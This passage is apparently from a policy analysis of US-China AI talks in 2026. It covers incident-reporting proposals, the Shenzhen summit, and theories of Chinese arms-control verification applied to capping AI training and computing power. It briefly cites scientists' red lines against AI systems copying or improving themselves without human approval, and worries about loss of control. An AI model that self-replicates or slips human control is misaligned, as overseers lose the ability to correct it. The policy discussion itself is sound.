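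Somebody close to the Chinese negotiators wants stricter terms. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an article on what the November round should discuss, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People involved on the Chinese side had told the account that time was short in September, so the details would have to wait until November. The article makes three suggestions:

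1. The two countries should agree how to classify risks, including what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control.
2. They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a country does not report one.
3. AI should become part of wider exchanges between the two countries, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other countries.

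The second suggestion is the most interesting, because penalties for not reporting would go further than anything in China's official AI proposals. They would make the channel more like the ITU's satellite register, where a state can lose rights by not reporting. But the article does not explain how one country would find out that the other had hidden an incident. Without outside monitoring, the penalty would apply mainly to incidents that had already become public. The article is also not a government proposal, although state-media accounts like this one sometimes publicise ideas that officials want to test without committing themselves.

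Jerry McNerney, a California state senator also interviewed for the account, suggested that California could start building trust and institutions while the federal government moved slowly. This could work for exchanges on testing methods, since many leading American AI companies are in California. But the US Constitution bars states from signing treaties, so California could not join an agreement to limit AI.

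### Did the November round take place?

There is no public confirmation that the round scheduled for November took place. On 17 November the two governments had still not announced a date. A week later, the Chinese news site Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026), who wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. A photo caption with the commentary still described the round as scheduled for November. If officials met in the last days of the month, neither government seems to have announced a result.

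Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the new dialogue, so the American side may have counted it as part of the process. The two governments have described this meeting and the September agreement rather differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
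| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Topics for November | Testing before release, human control and alerts | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Limits discussed in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", which the leaders did not define | Closer coordination to guard against safety risks |
| Military AI in Shenzhen | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control, with no separate promise on military use |

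The Chinese side of the last two rows comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention the incident channel or a round of the dialogue. Bessent described the military promise on American television the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him. He first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke only of major actions and operations. The second wording is much narrower, since it would hardly cover a military decision such as a drone selecting a truck to attack.

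If Xi accepted the promise as Bessent described it, it would cover much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But neither government has published an agreed text, and Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance, so for now the promise is at level 0.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its chip controls again. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In September, Amodei had asked for a crackdown on such remote access. The government may well have planned the measures for other reasons, but they probably strengthened the Chinese suspicion that American talk of a slowdown leads only to restrictions on China.

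### Gao Wen and the scientists who want limits

Chinese experts do not all agree about limits on AI. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, he said that "development is paramount" and that China should not accept restrictions on it "simply because of one concern or another". He thought regulation should make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises his remarks from a South China Morning Post report.

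Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told the same forum that the main question about AI was no longer what it can do but what it should do. He wanted clear laws, responsibilities and working standards (Xie 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). Xie's article, for the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the argument about a slowdown.

Some prominent Chinese scientists have asked for much stricter rules. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, have taken part since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not, for example, copy or improve itself without explicit human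 approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds.

At a meeting in Venice that September, they called for research on how countries could check each other's claims about AI safety. In July 2025 they met in Shanghai and asked for red lines that governments could verify. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

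These statements show that a Chinese scientist can publicly support binding limits, and even verification, without losing a senior position. But the signatories spoke for themselves, and the Chinese government has not adopted their red lines as a negotiating position. Official policy on economic growth is closer to Gao's view, while the foreign ministry's warnings about AI getting out of control are closer to Yao's. If Chinese leaders wanted a treaty, they could turn to respected experts at home to help design it. There is no public evidence that these experts have persuaded them yet.

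### Sign nothing, or start small

American opponents of an agreement have a good argument that the United States could lose its lead by keeping its word. If both countries promised to limit training, American companies would face courts, journalists and employees who might expose a violation. Chinese companies would face far fewer of these pressures, and a Chinese violation might stay secret for a long time. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking supports this argument, because outsiders took about three years to show that the hacking had returned. Bessent said that staying ahead was American laboratories' best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

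China has also cut off talks with the United States to show displeasure. It cancelled several military meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has been least willing to talk when relations are bad, which is when an AI alert channel is most useful.

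Chinese officials could reply that American promises don't last either. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Trump also revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Before the September summit, PBS News noted in the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that each country saw the other as the problem.

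Supporters of small steps accept most of this, but want to begin with measures that do not require trust and would do little harm if the other side cheated. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even this. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the plan to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He worries that without shared criteria for alerts, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

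The supporters can take some encouragement from that history. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, weeks before they signed the limited test ban. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, which is close to what the AI channel is meant to do. But they did not agree to regular on-site inspections of their nuclear missiles until 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on secrecy. The early steps may have helped, but they did not lead to inspections by themselves, and AI is developing too fast for a 24-year wait.

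The case against signing is convincing for a limit on training that outsiders could check only from a distance, but much weaker for an alert channel. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would be no worse off than it is now, as long as it kept up its own monitoring. An alert could reveal something about the sender's models, but each government can choose how to word its alerts. The main danger is political, because leaders could present an unused channel as proof that they have dealt with the risk.

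### What Washington has turned down

The United States is also an obstacle to an agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump said, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", using his government's term for AI, and added that he would not allow them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. His government has also opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI and voted against UN resolutions on military AI.

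The American position moved slightly between the two meetings, from no new guardrails to undefined minimum ones. But Trump has not publicly proposed to China a limit on training, and neither he nor Xi has offered to let the other country's inspectors into domestic data centres in return for the same access. The slowdown that China's commerce ministry attacked in September was a company executive's idea, and there is little sign that Trump would have accepted it.

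## Competing explanations of the pattern

Predicting how China would respond to an offer of mutual inspections depends on understanding why it has admitted inspectors in some fields but not in others. Scholars, officials and critics have given at least six explanations, and each fits at least one case poorly.

| Explanation | What one would expect | Hardest case to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty rules out foreign inspectors | China refuses them everywhere | Chemical weapons inspections |
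| The weaker side needs secrecy | China opens up as it grows stronger | American visits to Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s |
| China weighs what inspectors would see | It admits them where they would learn little of military use | The inspection rules of the test ban |
| China wants a good image and fears isolation | It gives way when most developing countries are on the other side | The 2022 vote on anti-satellite tests |
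| Verification serves containment | It resists checks the United States wants, especially when relations are bad | Joining the chemical weapons treaty after the *Yinhe* search |
| China wants to bind others and cheat | It signs agreements that are easy to break | The military AI declarations it declined |

### Sovereignty and the weaker side

The Chinese government's language points to sovereignty as the explanation. In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016), a collection of essays mostly by Chinese experts, Wu Riqiang of Renmin University traces the government's insistence that openness be voluntary to a paper China gave the UN in 1991. In 1993, a Chinese legislator, Peng Qingyuan, said that openness should leave every country with "undiminished security".

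China has let the chemical weapons inspectorate in hundreds of times, so its position on sovereignty cannot be a doctrine against foreign inspectors. A defender of the sovereignty explanation could reply that a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to a treaty. That is legally correct, but it means we cannot use the doctrine to predict when China will consent.

Nancy Gallagher makes a more useful distinction in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*. She reports that Chinese experts agree verification is an "integral part" of arms control treaties, but that China may refuse to give the same access as a stand-alone gesture of openness. This fits the chemical inspections and the voluntary reporting in the white papers, but not the space weapons treaty that China drafted with Russia, which was meant to be binding and had no verification.

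Chinese scholars more often attribute China's nuclear secrecy to weakness. The United States and Russia have enough weapons to risk being open about them, and Wu adds that Britain and France can publish their numbers because they always keep a quiet submarine at sea. When Wu was writing, China had a small force, mostly on land, and its submarines were noisy, so its ability to retaliate was uncertain. An attacker who knew exactly how many missiles China had, and where, might try to destroy them all. Wu thought China could still safely reveal the rough size of its arsenal, which he put at no more than 300 warheads.

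This explanation of why China hides its missiles is convincing. It also implies that China should become more open as it grows stronger, as Li Bin of Tsinghua University expected. He thought the survival of Chinese weapons would come to depend on their location rather than their number. Since then the arsenal has roughly doubled, but China has stopped publishing its plutonium figures and still lets nobody inspect its nuclear forces.

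The 1980s and 1990s fit the theory even less well. China was much weaker then, yet according to Wu it showed American visitors almost all of its nuclear weapons research and development sites, as well as its test sites. The hosts knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. Wu attributes this openness to greater trust between the two governments at the time. But seeing the laboratories and test sites would not have helped an attacker find the missiles, so the theory can still hold for the most dangerous secrets.

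### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a more general theory, in which states compare what an inspection proves with what it gives away. In their model one state might arm in secret while another tries to find out. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here *p* is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects the programme if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the state can lose if the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying.

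Suppose *p* is 10%, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *S* is 20. The expected gain from cheating is then 8. If the other side detects one attempt in ten, the expected loss is 3.8, so the state cheats. If the other side detects half of them, the expected loss is 11, so the state keeps its promise.

Inspectors raise *d*, but they may also learn where the inspected country is vulnerable. If they learn too much, the inspecting country may do better by breaking the deal and using what it learned. In some cases, any access that would reassure the inspecting country would be unsafe for the inspected one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Britain resisted inspections in the interwar years for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, so the problem is not unique to China or to dictatorships.

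The theory fits most of China's record. Inspectors at a chemical plant or a civilian reactor learn little that would help in a war, while inspectors at a missile base or a launch site could learn a great deal. It also explains why equal rules may not satisfy China. If American and Chinese inspectors made the same number of visits to each other's missile bases, the Americans would learn about a larger share of the other side's force.

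The test ban is harder to explain, because China agreed to let inspectors search a large area around a suspicious event, possibly near its own test site. But China had bargained for a rule that made such inspections difficult to approve. Its negotiator, Sha Zukang, still named the approval procedure among China's disappointments after the treaty was adopted, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre.

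In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds domestic politics to the theory. She argues that states that expect a rival to deceive them sometimes risk intensive verification when political change, such as a new leader, makes that rival's future uncertain. Gorbachev's rise to power is an obvious example. China's most intrusive commitments date from the last years of Deng Xiaoping's life, but they came in treaties among many countries, so they are hard to attribute to political change in a single country.

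### Isolation and the decision of 1996

Fear of exposure cannot explain why China agreed to stop nuclear testing. By 1996 China had carried out 46 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia. Gallagher cites Chinese weapons experts who said that a ban would halt or slow work on the lighter, more compact warheads China needed to put several on one missile.

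Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, studied the talks up to the autumn of 1995. He predicted that China would cooperate enough to protect its image but would not accept a ban in 1996 if the ban delayed new weapons. China proved him wrong in the final year, when it gave up its demands for a joint promise not to use nuclear weapons first and for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions. It also compromised on inspections and on the use of evidence from other countries' satellites.

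Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, gives more weight to how the talks affected the participants. He describes Chinese diplomats copying how others behaved in a new forum, caring about approval and embarrassment, and in some cases changing their minds. He concludes that China accepted more limits on itself because its officials had more contact with other countries in security institutions.

Gallagher doubts that China had learned to think about arms control as Americans did. She thinks it signed the test ban because the two larger powers had moved towards Chinese ideas. In 1982 China had said it would stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons if those powers did the same and halved their arsenals, and by the mid-1990s they had more or less met those terms. She agrees that image mattered, since developing countries had long wanted a test ban and China wanted them to see it as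 responsible.

If Johnston is right, regular meetings and pressure from developing countries could change China's position on AI, but if Gallagher is right, China would first want to see the United States restrain itself.

In December 2022, China voted against a resolution opposing destructive anti-satellite tests, even though most developing countries supported the resolution. This is a problem for the image theory. In Johnston's defence, his book covers only 1980 to 2000, when China was newer to these forums and needed acceptance more. But that also suggests that the pressure which worked in 1996 has weakened.

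### Trust first, or openness first

Many Chinese scholars think the United States uses demands for openness against its rivals. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, as summarised by Wu, describe a "dilemma of transparency" in which the United States asks a rival for information the rival is bound to refuse, then uses the refusal to discredit and contain it. Chen Zhou writes that Western countries would go on accusing China even if it revealed more. Guo Rui found that how much credit Western media gave China for openness depended on how friendly their governments were with China, not on how much China had revealed.

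Jiang applies a similar view to new technologies. He writes that Beijing blames the "unilateralism of specific countries", rather than the technologies themselves, for making the world less safe.

The underlying disagreement is about whether trust or agreement on details comes first. Wu says Chinese thinking starts from the whole relationship. If two countries trust each other, the details of openness will be easy to settle or will stop mattering. Western governments expect to build trust by settling the details. Wu acknowledges that the Chinese approach prevents progress while the larger quarrel continues. The American approach can make that quarrel worse through arguments over details.

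American behaviour has given China some reason for suspicion. Gallagher notes that around 2000 Congress barred Chinese officers from a long list of American military sites and activities, while the US government kept asking China to be more open.

China joined the chemical weapons treaty despite its suspicion. It ratified in April 1997, less than four years after the United States had wrongly accused the *Yinhe* and about a year after a military crisis over Taiwan. The best defence of the containment theory is that China objects more to inspection by Americans than to inspection in general. The treaty's inspectors belong to an international body, and the inspected country can protect unrelated secrets.

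### The charge that China would cheat

Some American analysts attribute the pattern to bad faith. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants an AI treaty for two reasons. First, they say it "intends to cheat". They argue that American law would enforce a treaty in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it in China. Second, they say China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They cite German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations in the Cold War, and want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent instead of negotiating.

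Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, also expects bad faith but sees China's motives differently. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he says that China uses safety talks to seek technology and is very unlikely to accept real limits. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that some blame Soviet concessions for the Soviet decline.

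These two accounts are hard to combine. If China could break an AI treaty whenever it liked, it would have little reason to avoid one. It would also have had little reason to turn down the military AI declarations of 2024 and 2026, which had no checks on compliance. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that a voluntary declaration does not bind the United States either, so a country that plans to cheat would gain nothing by signing.

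That limits the charge to firmer promises, for which the evidence is mixed. The return of commercial hacking after 2015 supports the charge, but China's satellite filings do not. Gallagher wrote in 2019 that China had kept its moratorium on nuclear tests even though its reasons to test grew soon after it signed the test ban. The United States now disputes this, but its accusation that China conducted a test in June 2020 remains unproven.

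A better answer to the charge does not depend on Chinese honesty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal with enough monitoring works between states that do not trust each other at all, so an AI treaty would depend on whether anyone could detect a violation in time. McGuire thinks an AI agreement would be impossible to verify at present, and Dodge and Hochberg call verification against a hostile government almost impossible. (They say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing that argument.) One of their examples is a model that writes a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. They are right that this kind of use is hard to verify, but their argument is less convincing for computing power, because their own plan to keep chips from China depends on knowing where the chips are.

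Of the six explanations, the calculation about exposure fits the most cases. But the image theory is also needed to explain what China did in 1996, and the containment theory to explain why China cares so much about who does the inspecting. Sovereignty and cheating are weaker explanations because neither shows why China accepted some inspections and refused others.

### Company secrets and invisible software

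In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe suggest asking how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely it is tied into the armed forces and the civilian economy, when states want to control it. Inspectors need more access if the uses look alike, and that access reveals more about other things if the ties are close.

AI does badly on both counts. Daley places a large AI data centre between a missile silo and a fermenter. A silo is large, immobile and built for one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. A data centre, in his account, is easy to find but may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the army at once.

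China accepted inspections of its chemical industry, which has many trade secrets, so company secrets alone need not prevent an AI treaty. But chemical inspectors can use a test that shows only whether a listed substance is present, and there is no equally narrow test yet for what a chip has been computing. Daley warns that even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might extract from the same data.

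Inspectors could also confirm that China had kept to a limit on training and still miss a dangerous system. A model can gain new abilities without further training by using more computing power when it answers a question, and better algorithms can let a permitted training run produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. The United States would therefore probably ask for more access, and China would have a stronger reason to suspect that the demands would never end.

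### China's shortage of computing power

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts China's share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. That share had been falling, and each of the largest American cloud companies owned more. McGuire estimated before the May 2026 summit that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms.

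The gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei will not close soon. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these figures put Nvidia's total computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Imports could change China's position much faster. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

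Dodge and Hochberg are right that a cap helps the side that is behind. Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses 20, and a treaty caps both at 40. The United States would have to cut its largest run by more than half, while China could double its own. The cap would help China even if China kept every promise.

Verifying the cap could reduce this gain for China. If American officials believed China could reach 60 units in an emergency, and inspectors discovered that it could reach only 25, the Americans would know that they could leave the treaty and be far ahead before China caught up. Khrushchev feared a similar discovery about Soviet missiles.

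Chip counts would also reveal how China gets around American export controls. McGuire says Chinese companies smuggle American chips and rent others abroad. If inspectors recorded the type and origin of every chip, or China declared them honestly, the information could help the United States close those routes. An international inspectorate could limit the damage by reporting only national totals. The United States could also promise not to act on what inspectors found, but China would have to believe the promise.

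Some information about China's computing power is already public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspections of large sites like this one would therefore reveal less than inspections of hidden missiles. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government lacks the information to know how China uses its computing power, and a treaty would need to check that use.

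The value of a cap to China also depends on what China wants from AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai contrasts an American "model-centric path", which relies on ever stronger models, with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path", which spreads AI through industry and government. Chan (2026) likewise told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, China would lose fairly little from a limit on the largest training runs. It is less clear that the army agrees. Qi Haotian writes in the same collection that neither country is willing to make the first concession on military AI, and Sun Chenghao expects problems of verification and trust to limit cooperation to less sensitive subjects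 for now.

McGuire would use the chip shortage to make China more willing to accept a treaty. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks tighter chip controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with an agreement because the United States could use its superior models to detect violations.

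The first part of this is plausible, but a wider gap would also give China more weakness to hide and make the United States less interested in a cap. Daley makes the second point about a milder deal, in which each country only declares its largest training runs in advance. The side that is behind may welcome the warning, but a leader that expects to stay ahead has no reason to give it. If China caught up instead, it would have less to fear from inspectors, but a cap would hold it back as much as it would hold back the United States.
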